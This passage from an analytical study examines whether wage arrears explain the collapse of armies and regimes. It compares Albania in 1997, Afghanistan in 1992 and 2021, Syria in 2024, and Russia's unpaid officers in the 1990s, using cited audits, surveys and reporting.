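Events in Eastern Europe can have had little influence at the start, because Benin's strikes began ten months before the Berlin Wall fell. Banégas thinks the Algerian riots of October 1988 had more influence. Kérékou also promised a conference two weeks before the fall of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, whose fate supposedly frightened African rulers into reform. The collapse of communist governments in autumn 1989 may still have made it easier for Kérékou to give up Marxism-Leninism, since he could expect less help from the Eastern bloc.

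French policy mattered more, but its timing varied from country to country. President François Mitterrand publicly linked French aid to democratic reform at the La Baule summit in June 1990, four months after Benin's conference. The speech may have encouraged the conferences that followed, but France had influence in Benin because the treasury was empty. Kérékou could have resisted a suspension of French aid much more easily if his government had been able to pay the teachers itself.

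## Albania in 1997: an army and police force that dissolved

Albania's soldiers and police abandoned their posts across much of the country in March 1997. Benin's civil servants had gone on strike because the state owed them months of wages, but the main accounts of Albania's crisis mention no missed payroll. Investment companies to which perhaps half the population had entrusted money had just failed. Losing their savings makes soldiers poorer, much as losing their wages would, so a wider loss of wealth might break an army even when the state is still paying its soldiers.

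### How the pyramid schemes worked

A pyramid scheme pays its early investors with money from later ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 depositors with $100 each, promises 8% a month and earns nothing. It owes $8,000 in interest in the first month, so it needs 80 new depositors. The total number of depositors must keep growing by 8% a month, to about 2,500 after a year and 6,300 after two. At 40% a month, the company would need about 57,000 depositors after one year and 3.2 million after two, almost the whole population of Albania. When growth slows, the payments stop, everyone demands their money back and little of it is left.

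Albania's three largest schemes, VEFA, Gjallica and Kamberi, paid depositors 4–5% a month until the end of 1995, according to Jarvis's International Monetary Fund study *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (2000). They owned some real businesses, such as VEFA's supermarkets, and many people believed they also profited from smuggling goods into Yugoslavia despite UN sanctions. The UN suspended the sanctions in December 1995, and the companies raised their rates a month later. In 1996 two new schemes with no real investments, Xhafferi and Populli, attracted more than a million depositors within a few months. By November Xhafferi was offering to triple depositors' money in three months.

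People sold their homes and farmers sold their livestock to invest in the schemes. Many assumed the government backed them. Several of the companies had contributed to the ruling Democratic Party's election campaign, and the prime minister accepted a medal marking VEFA's fifth anniversary.

In November 1996 the pyramid schemes owed $1.2 billion, almost half of a year's national output. Jarvis's later tally, based largely on auditors' reports, puts their debts at $1.7 billion, or 64% of output, and their depositors at 1,687,000, or 51% of the population. The depositor count includes anyone with money in two schemes twice, so the true share was lower. Even so, Smith and Pechous (1999), in *Crisis Management and Conflict Resolution in Late 20th Century Europe*, write that almost every family had invested something.

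### From the first default to the loss of the south

A scheme called Sude defaulted on 19 November 1996, and new deposits in the others stopped. In January 1997 Sude and Gjallica declared bankruptcy, which set off riots, especially in the southern port of Vlora, where Gjallica was based. The government froze $250 million that Xhafferi and Populli held in banks and began returning it to depositors. It refused to compensate anyone from the budget, although President Sali Berisha told supporters on 28 January that it was working to repay them "penny for penny".

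In late February crowds in Vlora stormed police stations and military warehouses and took over the town. Parliament declared a state of emergency on 2 March. This allowed the government to deploy the army, though police were to remain the first line of defence, according to Associated Press' *Albanian parliament passes state emergency*. Tanks entered the southern town of Gjirokaster around 5 March and met little resistance. But the broadcaster RFE/RL (1997) was already describing the army as "disintegrating", with soldiers reportedly deserting and leaving their bases undefended. Armed civilians soon took Gjirokaster.

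The government resigned on 8 March, but Berisha remained president. By mid-March the state had lost the south, where towns had set up their own governments, called National Salvation Committees (Jusufi, 2017, *Albania's Transformation since 1997*). The state also lost depots in the north. Prison guards abandoned their posts, and hundreds of inmates went free. About 2,000 people died in the revolt, the government's response and the chaos that followed, according to Human Rights Watch (1998).

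Looters took 549,775 weapons and more than 839 million pieces of ammunition from state arsenals, according to Global Initiative's *Unburying guns from Albania's past*. That is about one gun for every six Albanians. Brown, in *The Munitions Challenge in Albania*, puts the number of weapons at more than 600,000, and Jarvis puts it at almost one million. The figure of 549,775 is probably less exact than it looks, because many of the depots were unguarded when looters emptied them.

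In April an Italian-led force of about 7,000 foreign soldiers arrived at the new government's invitation to restore order.

### Low pay without arrears

The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Besieged Leader Fights Mobs With Mobs* quotes a Western diplomat who explained the army's failure to fight by saying that its soldiers "make two bucks a month". The diplomat presumably meant conscripts, because *Selected Political and Human Rights Issues* puts the average Albanian salary in 1996 at about $90 a month. *Context Analysis & Chronology of the Security Sector Reform in Albania 1991-2009* (2011), from the Albanian think tank Institute for Democracy and Mediation, reports that pay, food and clothing took up 98.4% of the 1996 military budget, leaving nothing for operations. Conscripts still lacked adequate food, water and shelter. Smith and Pechous quote one who asked why he should fight if nobody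 cared about his welfare.

Conscripts were also poor in 1996, when the army held together, so low pay cannot explain why it dissolved in March 1997, though it may explain why soldiers would not risk their lives. A missed payday would have made little difference to someone earning $2 a month. Conscripts had probably stayed in their barracks mainly because the state could punish them for leaving, and that threat meant little once the state had lost control of whole towns.

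The government's finances were weakening before the revolt. Revenue fell from 23.9% of national output in 1995 to 18.3% in 1996. One likely reason was the end of sanctions on Yugoslavia, since taxes on oil passing through to that country had been worth about 1% of output. The government still raised wages before the May 1996 election and financed most of its deficit domestically.

Prices rose 28% in the first half of 1997. If they rose steadily, a wage frozen at New Year would have lost only about 8% of its value by early March. The larger fall in real pay came after the army had dissolved. Over the following year, prices rose by about 50% and public sector wages by about 20%, so real wages in the public sector fell by about a fifth. Revenue also collapsed after the revolt, because rioters had burned customs posts and tax offices. The fiscal crisis was therefore largely a result of the army's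 disintegration, although such a crisis is supposed to come first.

### Whether lost savings can act like lost pay

Soldiers and police who had invested in the schemes could have lost far more from them than from the fall in real wages. Xhafferi owed its average depositor about $250, nearly three months of the average salary, and VEFA owed its average depositor $7,700, or seven years' salary. The schemes had also provided a second income. At the 8% a month that VEFA was paying in late 1996, a deposit of $1,125 earned as much as the average job. Tirana Times describes an employer who offered twice the public sector wage and could hire nobody, because local people earned more from the schemes. When the interest payments stopped, these people lost income much as unpaid employees do.

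Losing savings affects a soldier's choices differently from losing a wage. A soldier who stops being paid has less reason to stay. Lost savings, however, are gone whether the soldier stays or deserts, and someone who has just lost an outside income needs a wage more than before. By the logic of the formal models, the collapse of the pyramid schemes should have made career officers and police more determined to keep their jobs.

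The losses could have weakened the forces in another way. The crowds wanted their money back, and a police officer with a deposit stood to gain if they got it, so even an officer who wanted to keep the job had a reason to stand aside. Officers who blamed the government for the schemes might also have been unwilling to defend it. Conscripts probably had little money of their own in the schemes, but some had families who had sold a house or a herd to invest and might need them at home.

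The evidence that lost savings helped dissolve the army and police is only circumstantial. Investment in the pyramid schemes was so common that many soldiers and police must have lost money, but there seems to be no record of how many did or how it affected them. Jarvis says that investment was highest in the south, where the revolt was strongest. That fits the explanation, but it would also fit if only civilians had been angry about their savings. Northern troops also gave up their depots, although their region had probably lost less.

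Most depositors also lost less than the averages for VEFA suggest. Xhafferi and Populli held almost nine-tenths of all accounts, and their depositors eventually recovered 50–60% of their money. The average Xhafferi depositor therefore lost about six weeks' salary, though in March nobody could count on this recovery.

Repaying all $1.2 billion that the schemes owed would have taken more than two years of government revenue. At about $1,000 per account, reimbursing only 10,000 soldiers and police would have cost around $10 million, or 2% of annual revenue. The government does not appear to have tried this, and it would probably have enraged everyone else.

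### An army run on party loyalty

The army's weakness may have had more to do with politics than money. Danopoulos and Skandalis (2011), in *The Military and its Role in Albania's Democratization*, argue that the government's reforms damaged the army so badly that it could not have obeyed an order to suppress the revolt. After the Democratic Party won power in 1992, it removed most of the security forces' personnel, including 98% of the intelligence service, and chose replacements for their loyalty to the party. By 1995 the government had cut military personnel by 40% and closed the military academy for two years. Smith and Pechous report that military intelligence officers hid opposing views from their superiors because they feared being on the next dismissal list.

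Brokaj (2001) agrees in *Civil-Military Relations in Albania* that political appointments ruined discipline and morale. But he was defence minister in 1997–98, according to the Austrian army (Bundesheer) biography *Prof. Dr. Sabit Brokaj*, so he had reason to blame the previous government. A Tirana Times article traces the decline in discipline much further back, to 1966, when the communist regime abolished military ranks.

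The rebels had experienced commanders. A retired general organized the early stage of the revolt in the southern town of Saranda, and Jusufi describes other generals leading armed committees in the south. The government may have dismissed some of these generals in its purges and so helped supply the revolt with leaders.

Choosing officers for their loyalty does not always ruin an army. Gnassingbé Eyadéma filled Togo's army with loyalists, and they rescued him in 1991. Albania's intelligence service, the SHIK, also appears to have stayed loyal to Berisha after its purge. During the revolt he put its chief, instead of the army's chief of staff, in command of restoring order. The Institute for Democracy and Mediation's *(Un)Democratic Control of the Albanian Armed Forces* (2021) interprets this as a sign of how little he trusted the military. The army also depended on conscripts, who did not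 owe their positions to the Democratic Party and could not expect the party to give them careers.

### Refusing to fire, or following orders

Two air force pilots flew to Italy on 4 March and asked for asylum, saying they had been ordered to fire on civilians in Gjirokaster. As asylum seekers, they had reason to stress that motive, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Defiance* also mentions widespread reports that soldiers were unwilling to confront protesters. Other units obeyed orders. Government jets reportedly bombed a town outside Saranda, and armoured columns kept moving south. It is unclear how many soldiers refused to fight because they knew or sympathized with the people they faced, and how many refused out of fear.

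Some soldiers may have left on their commanders' orders rather than deserted. The retired general in Saranda said that the barracks doors had been "flung open", and suggested that Berisha wanted to provoke chaos by arming civilians. A priest near the northern town of Shkoder had heard that generals there had instructions to leave the depots open.

Berisha's supporters did receive guns. According to a Western diplomat, the Democratic Party handed them out at its headquarters in the capital, Tirana. Berisha is less likely to have planned the looting in the south, because it armed people who were demanding his resignation. The general had helped lead the revolt and had an interest in blaming Berisha. An Italian diplomatic source also thought it highly unlikely that Berisha had masterminded the entire insurgency.

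Whatever started the desertions, staying soon became dangerous. Rioters targeted the police, and attackers in Vlora killed four SHIK officers. Civilians gained more rifles with each looted depot, and units had less reason to stay as others left. The formal models give a similar example, in which soldiers desert once enough others have gone.

Albania gives little support to the claim that armies dissolve because their wages stop. Years of neglect and political appointments better explain why its forces were too weak to resist, and the failure of the pyramid schemes explains why so many civilians rose against them at once. Soldiers may have been less willing to fight because they had lost their own savings, but this is a plausible guess.

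### Berisha's last months in office

Berisha stayed in office for more than three months after his army disintegrated. He had armed supporters in Tirana and the north, and he agreed to early elections and a coalition government under Bashkim Fino of the opposition Socialist Party. No officer tried to take power during that time. Abazi (2004), in *Defense Reform of the Albanian Armed Forces*, notes that Albania's army had no tradition of intervening in politics, and by then few officers had troops to lead in a coup.

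The state's collapse was also brief. Foreign troops had stabilized the capital and the northern cities by spring, and the interim government began restoring tax collection in May. Albania would therefore not count as a collapsed state under Lambach and colleagues' definition, which requires at least six months without effective government.

In May 1996, police violently broke up a rally against an election that Berisha's party was widely believed to have rigged. By the election of 29 June 1997, he had few police left who could do the same, and foreign soldiers and observers were there to protect the vote. The Socialists won by a landslide, and Berisha resigned in July.

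## Afghanistan and Syria: armies paid from abroad or hardly paid

The Afghan armies of 1992 and 2021 and the Syrian army of 2024 collapsed after foreign supporters had left or stopped sending supplies, whereas in Albania foreign soldiers arrived after the army had dissolved. The Soviet Union and later the United States paid much of the cost of Afghanistan's soldiers. Syria paid its own conscripts, though very little, and relied on Russia, Iran and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah for much of its fighting strength.

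### Najibullah without Soviet troops

The communist government of Mohammad Najibullah lasted more than three years after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, although many foreign observers had expected it to fall to the mujahideen, the Islamist rebels, within months. The Soviet Union kept sending weapons, cash, fuel and food, worth about $3 billion a year by common estimates. This aid allowed the government to survive a severe loss of domestic revenue after natural gas exports, once a major source of its income, stopped in 1989.

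Najibullah used the aid to supply the army and hire militias. The most important militia leader was Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Uzbek commander from the northern province of Jowzjan, whose fighters went wherever regular troops could not hold their ground. Militia leaders passed some of the money and goods on to their men, so the militias' loyalty depended on regular deliveries. Food was especially useful as pay because it kept its value when prices rose.

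In September 1991 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop arming the two sides in the Afghan war from 1 January 1992. The agreement covered only weapons, but the Soviet Union dissolved before it took effect, and Russia let the rest of the aid lapse. Fuel shortages grounded much of the Afghan air force, food ran short in Kabul, and Najibullah had little left to give the militias.

Dostum turned against Najibullah within weeks. The immediate dispute was over General Abdul Momen, a Tajik who commanded the garrison at Hairatan, on the northern border. Najibullah tried to replace him with a Pashtun, from Afghanistan's largest ethnic group. Momen refused to go, and Dostum backed him. In March the two joined mujahideen commanders in taking Mazar-i-Sharif, the main city of the north. Najibullah announced that he was willing to resign, which gave his remaining officers good reason to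 look for new allies. In April Dostum's men stopped him from leaving through Kabul airport, and the mujahideen took the capital later that month.

The anthropologist Thomas Barfield, interviewed for SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), attributed the regime's survival after 1989 largely to Najibullah's leadership. That may explain how he made such good use of Soviet aid, but the end of that aid better explains the timing of his fall in 1992, since the leader had not changed. It is harder to say how much the lost wages mattered by themselves, because Dostum also had an ethnic grievance and could see that Najibullah would soon run out of fuel and ammunition.

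### Who paid Afghan soldiers in 2021

The United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghan security forces after 2002. By 2019 it was providing more than $3 billion a year, including more than $750 million for salaries at the defence and interior ministries, according to SIGAR's *DOD'S Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022). It had promised to keep paying salaries until 2024. The United States had withdrawn its troops but was still funding the payroll when the Taliban, the Islamist movement it had driven from power in 2001, took Kabul on 15 August 2021.

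SIGAR's payroll audit can show how much money American officials sent and whether records supported the payments, but the auditors worked from Virginia and could not count soldiers at checkpoints. The more than 40 interviews SIGAR conducted for its 2023 inquiry into the collapse are better evidence of what soldiers experienced and believed. However, many interviewees were former ministers and generals with reputations to protect, and the US Defense and State Departments refused SIGAR access to their staff.

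An Afghan soldier's wages passed through several institutions before reaching him. The defence ministry recorded attendance in a computerized payroll system, and an American command in Kabul estimated the cost and sent the money to Afghanistan's central bank. The finance ministry then directed it to commercial banks, which credited the soldiers' accounts. Soldiers without accounts still got cash through the "trusted agents" who had skimmed police wages. Soldiers at a remote post could therefore go unpaid even when the United States had funded the payroll in full.

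### The $232 million in questionable payments

The audit identified about $232 million in questionable salary payments over less than two years. American officials had calculated $191.9 million outside the payroll system, and the other $40.1 million exceeded what the system's reports supported. Some of the money probably reached real soldiers. In November 2019, for example, the ministry had not finished registering its personnel, so the American command multiplied an average of $487.79 by an estimated 180,000 people and sent $87.8 million for two months' pay, or about $244 per person per month.

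The audit also found that people registered in the payroll system did not receive almost $55 million in salary between January and September 2020. At $244 a month, 180,000 people would have earned about $395 million over those nine months, so roughly a seventh of the army's pay may not have arrived. SIGAR could not tell how many of these people were real. American officials said the finance ministry could change the payment data without their noticing, as long as the total stayed the same.

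### How many ghost soldiers there were

Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, said that at least 80% of the 300,000 listed soldiers and police were ghosts, which would have left at most 60,000 people to defend the country. The American command, by contrast, reported in June 2021 that it had taken biometric data, such as fingerprints, from 97% of defence ministry personnel and almost 98% of interior ministry personnel. General Sami Sadat, who commanded an army corps in the south, told SIGAR that ghost soldiers had stopped being a concern in the army during the last two years.

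These accounts are less contradictory than they look, because Payenda counted soldiers who had deserted or died as well as people who had never existed. Fingerprints prove that a recruit existed on the day of enrolment. If the recruit deserted a week later, a commander could keep reporting him present and take his wage. American and Afghan inspectors had made surprise visits to catch this, but the visits stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic.

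The auditors found 7,100 duplicate and 1,009 invalid identity numbers in 175,195 army records, together less than 5% of the total. They also found two people with a recorded birth year of 1900 and one recorded as joining the force in 2050. Checks like these can expose invented soldiers but would miss most deserters.

In 2017 SIGAR reported that the army was losing about a third of its members every year. At that rate, if nobody had recruited replacements or removed the names of those who left, 80% of the names would have been ghosts after about four years. The army did recruit, and officials removed some names, so Payenda's figure is probably too high for the army before the Taliban's final offensive. It may be closer to the truth for the last weeks, when whole units were surrendering.

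Even before then, the police had fewer people than their payroll showed. Masoud Andarabi, interior minister until March 2021, could find only 6,000 of the 17,000 members of the Afghan Local Police, a village force. Shortly before the collapse, an official who had believed that 14,000 police were defending Kandahar City reportedly learned that there were 700. Payenda blamed commanders and their superiors for the ghost personnel, but his own ministry handled the payroll, so he had an interest in blaming others.

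Ghost soldiers made it riskier for real ones to stay. A soldier who expected 30 comrades at a post and found ten had more work to do and was less likely to survive an attack. The formal models predict that such a soldier would need higher pay to stay, but the commander was keeping the missing men's wages.

### Months without pay

Fawzia Koofi, a former deputy speaker of parliament, met members of the security forces who had fled from the northern province of Badakhshan to Tajikistan. They told her that people at one important checkpoint had received no food for four days and no pay for six months, and that the rest of the district fell after the checkpoint did. A former spokesman for the security forces said soldiers sold their weapons because they expected to get only 30% of their wages. Conditions varied between services, and one air force pilot said he was always paid on time.

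The Taliban took advantage of the arrears by offering police forgiveness and 5,000 afghanis for travel, according to a former senior official. That was about $60, or roughly a quarter of average monthly army pay in the 2019 estimate. Police who had gone months without wages took the offer and left. Nearby soldiers assumed that the police had made a deal and that the Taliban would slaughter anyone who remained, so they fled too. A few unpaid posts could therefore cause units whose own pay was up to date to flee.

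The expectation of collapse probably also caused some of the arrears in soldiers' pay. Payenda said that officials began stealing more in the final months because they expected the republic to disappear, and its records with it.

Many Afghan soldiers had relied on the United States to make their own government pay them. American officials, unlike the soldiers, could withhold money from a ministry or ask where it had gone. When American troops left Bagram, their largest air base, in July 2021, a senior security official took it as a sign that foreign salary support had ended too. Washington still intended to pay and had promised wages until 2024, but few of its advisers remained to check that commanders passed the money on. The promise therefore meant little to soldiers who doubted that their commanders would do so.

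### The grounded helicopters

The air force was the government's greatest advantage over the Taliban, and foreign mechanics kept it flying. Afghan mechanics could do most of the maintenance on its older, Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters, and in 2017 American trainers expected them to do all of it by 2019. But the United States was replacing the Mi-17 with the more complicated American Black Hawk, partly in protest at Russia's annexation of Crimea and partly because Russian spare parts were hard to get. This delayed the date when Afghans could maintain their own aircraft to at least 2030. In 2020 foreign contractors were still doing all the maintenance on the Black Hawks.

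The withdrawal agreement that the United States signed with the Taliban in February 2020 required the contractors to leave with the troops. The air force lost three-quarters of its American-contracted mechanics between April and June 2021. General Hibatullah Alizai, the army's last chief of staff, said contractors had been able to repair a Black Hawk within 24 hours. After they left, a damaged one had to go to Dubai for weeks or months, and a single bullet could ground it. Sadat estimated that 60% of the Black Hawks were out of action within months.

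The Afghan air force had to fly its remaining aircraft more. The Taliban had cut many roads, so isolated posts depended on helicopters for ammunition, food and medical evacuation. American airstrikes had fallen from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and the Afghan air force tried to make up for the decline, carrying out 491 strikes in June 2021 alone. By the end of that month, all its available aircraft were at least 25% overdue for maintenance.

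Soldiers in the western province of Badghis surrendered after running out of water and bullets. Back pay might have made the Taliban's money less tempting, but the soldiers could not have used their pay to buy water or bullets while they were surrounded.

### How SIGAR ranks the causes

SIGAR's interim report, *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), called the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors the "single most important factor" in the collapse. The final report lists that decision first among six short-term causes. The others are the sudden reduction in American military support, the forces' dependence on that support, President Ashraf Ghani's constant replacement of commanders, the lack of a national security plan and the Taliban's skilful campaign. Unpaid wages are not among the six, but the report lists corruption as one of eight longer-term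 causes and treats late pay as one reason for low morale. The Defense Department disputed some of the report's conclusions.

The timing supports this ranking. Afghan soldiers and police had put up with late and stolen pay for more than a decade without a general collapse, but the Taliban took 33 of the 34 provincial capitals in ten days in August 2021. The behaviour of individual units also suggests that pay was secondary. Air force pilots flew to Tajikistan and Uzbekistan once Ghani had fled, even though their service seems to have been paid more reliably. An army corps in Helmand kept fighting for two days after he left, until it was told to stop.

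Ghani's appointments may have done as much damage as the arrears. By 2021 he had replaced almost all the army's corps commanders and more than half of the district police chiefs. Many of the new chiefs had no local connections and could not persuade residents to help defend their districts. Former generals' agreement on the effect of the withdrawal is more convincing because they disagree about much else, though they have an obvious interest in blaming the president and the Americans for a defeat that was partly their own fault.

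Falling domestic revenue does not explain Afghanistan's collapse. The Taliban did not seize the Shirkhan Bandar border crossing, which earned millions of dollars a day in customs revenue, until 22 June 2021, when the withdrawal of foreign troops was well under way and districts were already surrendering.

### A Syrian conscript's pay

Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript, was at an outpost near the rebel-held city of Idlib when Syrian rebels attacked on 27 November 2024. His officer phoned from another post behind the front line and told him to stand and fight. Al-Khouli changed into civilian clothes, dropped his rifle and walked away. Others saw him leave and followed, according to Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024). President Bashar al-Assad's regime, which had survived 13 years of civil war, fell on 8 December.

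Al-Khouli earned 500,000 Syrian pounds a month, or about $40, and sometimes spent it all on food because others had stolen the army's rations. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army* reports that retreating soldiers had last been paid barely more than $20. Both figures could be right, since soldiers' pay varied and the pound was losing value. Al-Khouli had already deserted once, and the army had caught him, jailed him for 52 days and sent him to the outpost. This suggests that fear of punishment kept him there more than his wage did.

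Soldiers with money could buy their way out. In al-Khouli's unit this cost $100, two and a half months of his pay. Other officers sent soldiers home and collected their salaries, which created ghost soldiers much like Afghanistan's. Al-Khouli's post should have had nine soldiers but had three, and an Iraqi militia commander knew of a platoon of 30 with only eight men present.

Reuters interviewed a dozen people, including two deserters and three senior Syrian officers, but could not independently verify al-Khouli's story. The sample is too small to show how common such bribes were. Deserters speaking days after Assad's fall also had good reason to stress how badly the old army had treated them.

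### The pay rise of 4 December

In 2021 Assad had tried to keep up with inflation by roughly doubling military salaries, but prices more than doubled that year, so soldiers were no better off. He raised pay by another 50% in February 2024. On 4 December, after the rebels had taken Aleppo, the country's second city, he decreed a further 50% on soldiers' fixed salaries, according to Enab Baladi's *Al-Assad raises soldiers' salaries by 50%* (2024). This raise covered career soldiers but excluded conscripts like al-Khouli.

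Hama fell the next day and Damascus three days after that, so few soldiers can have received the extra money. Even if the decree had covered al-Khouli, it would have added only about $20 a month when staying could get him killed. In Enab Baladi's *11 days end 53 years* (2024), Muhsen AlMustafa, a researcher at the Omran Center for Strategic Studies, describes the raise as an attempt to support a collapsing army psychologically. He adds that the regime had weakened itself over the previous two years by discharging soldiers when it thought it had won the war.

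### The allies who had left

Iranian advisers and their militia allies had run much of the Syrian army's operational command. Many advisers left after Israeli airstrikes in the spring of 2024, including one on 1 April that killed senior Iranian commanders in Damascus. Most of Hezbollah's fighters had gone home to Lebanon by October to fight Israel. A senior Syrian officer told New Lines Magazine that Russia's advisers in Aleppo had also planned to withdraw before the rebels attacked, and that ordinary Syrian troops did not know.

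Army units in Aleppo then received no clear plan and had to decide for themselves what to do. Iraqi militias sent more fighters in December but could no longer reach the Iranian advisers. The officer said Russia's air force stayed out of the counteroffensive entirely, but Reuters reports that both sides described Russian strikes on rebels advancing towards Hama and Homs. The strikes seem to have happened, but few capable ground troops remained to exploit them.

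The loss of allies explains the timing of the collapse better than low pay. Syrian soldiers had been poor for years while the front lines barely moved, but in 2024 they could no longer count on their allies' help. Low pay helps explain why the army could not hold out alone, since it encouraged the bribes that emptied front-line posts. Better wages might have kept more soldiers at their posts in the first days, but those soldiers would still have had no working command.

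Syrian commanders also worsened the shortage. According to the same officer, an elite division near Aleppo shrank from more than 30,000 troops to 11,000 within two months of a change of command, amid a feud between two generals. Damascus rejected a proposal to grant amnesty to deserters who returned. The officer was abroad and awaiting "reconciliation" with Syria's new rulers when he gave this account, so he had reason to blame his former superiors.

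### What a foreign paymaster changes

A foreign patron can keep an army paid when domestic revenue collapses, as the Soviet Union did after Afghanistan's gas exports stopped. The ruler is then in danger if the patron withdraws, which can happen for reasons unrelated to domestic revenue. The Soviet Union stopped supporting Najibullah because it was itself collapsing, and two American presidents decided to leave Afghanistan to end a long war.

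Syria was different because its allies supplied commanders, fighters and aircraft more than wages. Hezbollah left because of its own war with Israel, and Assad could not have replaced its officers by paying his own officers more. Such foreign help is harder to replace than money, which a government can at least try to borrow or print.

Patrons can also pay a ruler's rivals. Alizai complained that in 2021, when the government needed money for soldiers' salaries, India gave money to Dostum and other northern leaders, and the United Arab Emirates gave Dostum about 200 new Land Cruisers. The Taliban took the cars, and Dostum, who had left Najibullah in 1992, fled to Uzbekistan.

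When a foreign backer announces that it will leave, soldiers have time to act before its support ends. President Joe Biden said in April 2021 that American forces would leave by 11 September. In May, at least 200 soldiers surrendered at six bases in one province, and troops at another 26 bases and outposts surrendered after private talks with the Taliban. A soldier who expected the army to fail in September was safer making a deal in June, while the Taliban still had a reason to offer one. Kabul fell almost four weeks before the deadline, while the United States was still committed to paying the soldiers defending it.

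## Russia in the 1990s and Lebanon since 2019: unpaid wages without collapse

Mobutu and Assad fell when their armies were badly paid, but badly paid armies elsewhere may have stayed in place, and a researcher who looks only at collapses will miss them. In *Russia's Passive Army*, Taylor (2001) makes the same criticism of research on coups, much of which covers only countries that had a coup. In Russia in the 1990s, the state fell months behind on officers' pay. In Lebanon, the currency has lost almost all its value since 2019, and soldiers' wages fell with it. Neither army overthrew the government, and neither state collapsed.

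Neither country was a closed autocracy. Russians voted for a president and a parliament, and Lebanon's parties, which divide power among the country's religious communities, competed in elections. Unpaid workers could also strike and complain in public. The two cases therefore show that a government can survive long wage arrears, but a dictator with the same arrears might not. In Lebanon, one prime minister resigned during mass protests in October 2019 and another after the explosion in Beirut's port in August 2020, but the established parties kept control of parliament.

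### How much employers owed in Russia

Late pay became a serious problem in Russia in 1993. In *How Late to Pay?*, Earle and Sabirianova (2002) used a national household survey to measure how many employees were owed overdue wages each autumn. The averages below include employees with no overdue wages.

| Group | Share with overdue wages | Average months overdue |
|---|---|---|
| All employees, 1994 | 41% | 1.1 |
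| All employees, 1995 | 42% | 1.1 |
| All employees, 1996 | 60% | 1.9 |
| Armed forces, 1996 | 92% | 3.9 |
| Agriculture, 1996 | 82% | 4.3 |
| Education, 1996 | 70% | 1.9 |
| Manufacturing, 1996 | 63% | 1.9 |
| Retail, 1996 | 27% | 0.6 |
| Banking, 1996 | 10% | 0.4 |

The armed forces figure comes from only 50 people, all officers or service workers who lived off base. Taylor reports that for several years more than 70% of officers regularly got their pay late, sometimes by months.

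The crisis peaked around 1998. At the start of that year, official statistics put overdue wages at about $8 billion, or roughly three months' salary per employee at the 66,100 firms that owed money. *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (Javeline 2003) puts the peak at $10 billion and the share of workers affected at about 70%. The state budget accounted for only a tenth of the official total. Employers across the economy owed the rest, although the government caused some of those arrears by not paying its defence contractors.

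Late wages in Russia were still worth waiting for. Prices rose by an average of about 6% a month between September 1994 and September 1996, so a wage paid four months late had lost only roughly a fifth of its value.

### Why employers paid late and workers stayed

Firms that were shrinking or short of cash had larger arrears, but some healthy firms paid late too. In 1996, 54% of employees at firms whose workforce had grown by more than a tenth in a year were owed overdue wages.

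Earle and Sabirianova suggest several reasons why a manager with money in the bank might hold wages back. A Russian firm could legally use only one bank account, so paying staff could alert the tax office that it had cash. Short-term government debt paid 30–150% a year, while employers owed no interest on late wages. A manager who appeared unable to pay might also win a subsidy. The survey could not measure these motives directly, but it does show that managers chose whom to pay. Among firms with at least four employees in the survey, 47% owed wages to some of those employees and not to others in 1996.

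The government also delayed payments deliberately. The finance ministry withheld a fifth of every item of federal spending in the last quarter of 1993 to reduce the deficit. Such cuts left officials, teachers and health workers waiting for their pay.

One reason workers put up with unpaid wages was that courts rarely enforced wage debts, so someone who quit usually lost the money or went to the back of the queue. Larger arrears made a job less attractive but also more costly to leave. Workers with larger arrears were more likely to change jobs where few local employers paid late, but less likely to do so where more than about 60% of local employees had overdue wages, probably because a new employer might not pay them either. Earle, Spicer and Sabirianova Peter (2004), in *Community Norms and Organizational Practices*, argue that late pay gained legitimacy as it spread through a community.

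### Why unpaid Russians seldom protested

For *The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (2003), Javeline surveyed 2,026 adults across Russia in 1998. People who could say more specifically who was to blame for the wage arrears were more likely to protest, but many could not say. Managers would tell workers that customers had not paid, and those customers might be state agencies waiting for money from Moscow.

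The link may run partly in the other direction, since people at demonstrations hear speeches about who is responsible. But it fits Maggie Dwyer's interviews with African mutineers, who usually blamed particular senior officers for their missing pay.

Confusion about who was to blame for unpaid wages probably explains why Russia's factory workers stayed quiet better than it explains why its soldiers did. Officers worked directly for the state, and at least one well-known general told them that President Boris Yeltsin was at fault.

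### Why the Russian army did not revolt

Conditions in the army were bad enough for many experts to expect a coup. According to Taylor, the military budget fell by 62% after 1992, and more than 125,000 officers had no apartment of their own. Some units lost electricity and telephone service because they had not paid their bills. In 1998 the defence ministry issued instructions on finding food in the forest, and some units received dog food. At a conference in early 1997, Russian specialists estimated a 60% chance of a coup, chaos or the army's disintegration within 12 to 18 months, while the Americans there estimated 30–40%.

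Officers got by much as unpaid civilians did. They guarded shops or drove taxis, grew potatoes, accepted goods in place of cash and relied on their spouses' earnings. Some stole army fuel and weapons and sold them, in a few cases to the Chechen separatists the army was fighting.

Taylor attributes the absence of a coup to officers' belief that choosing the country's rulers was not their job. In polls between 1992 and 1997, 75–90% of Russian officers opposed military rule or a political role for the army. In Ecuador, where the army has often intervened in politics, fewer than 20% of officers in the 1950s and 1960s considered intervention illegitimate. Russia's last successful military coup was in 1801.

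The crisis of October 1993 gave officers a chance to back a rival president. Yeltsin had dissolved parliament, which responded by naming Vice-President Alexander Rutskoi, a former general more sympathetic to the army's demands, as president. The generals tried to stay neutral and stormed the parliament building for Yeltsin only after the defence minister had obtained a written order. This supports Taylor's view that they cared more about who had the right to command them than about who would pay them better, although the worst wage arrears were still to come.

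General Lev Rokhlin, who chaired parliament's defence committee, tried to organize the discontent. In 1997 he blamed Yeltsin for the army's ruin, called on him to resign and founded the Movement in Support of the Army. Few soldiers joined. Rokhlin was killed in the summer of 1998 in what Taylor calls a domestic dispute, and the movement won 0.59% of the vote in the parliamentary election of December 1999. That result is weak evidence of its support while Rokhlin was alive, but even then he was trying to build a public movement, which is poorly suited to preparing a coup.

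Polls are weak evidence about plots, because an officer planning a coup is unlikely to tell a pollster. Taylor also estimates that 10–20% of officers were more open to intervening, and a coup can begin with far fewer. But the majority's beliefs can restrain the minority, because plotters have little reason to try if they expect most of the army to resist them or do nothing.

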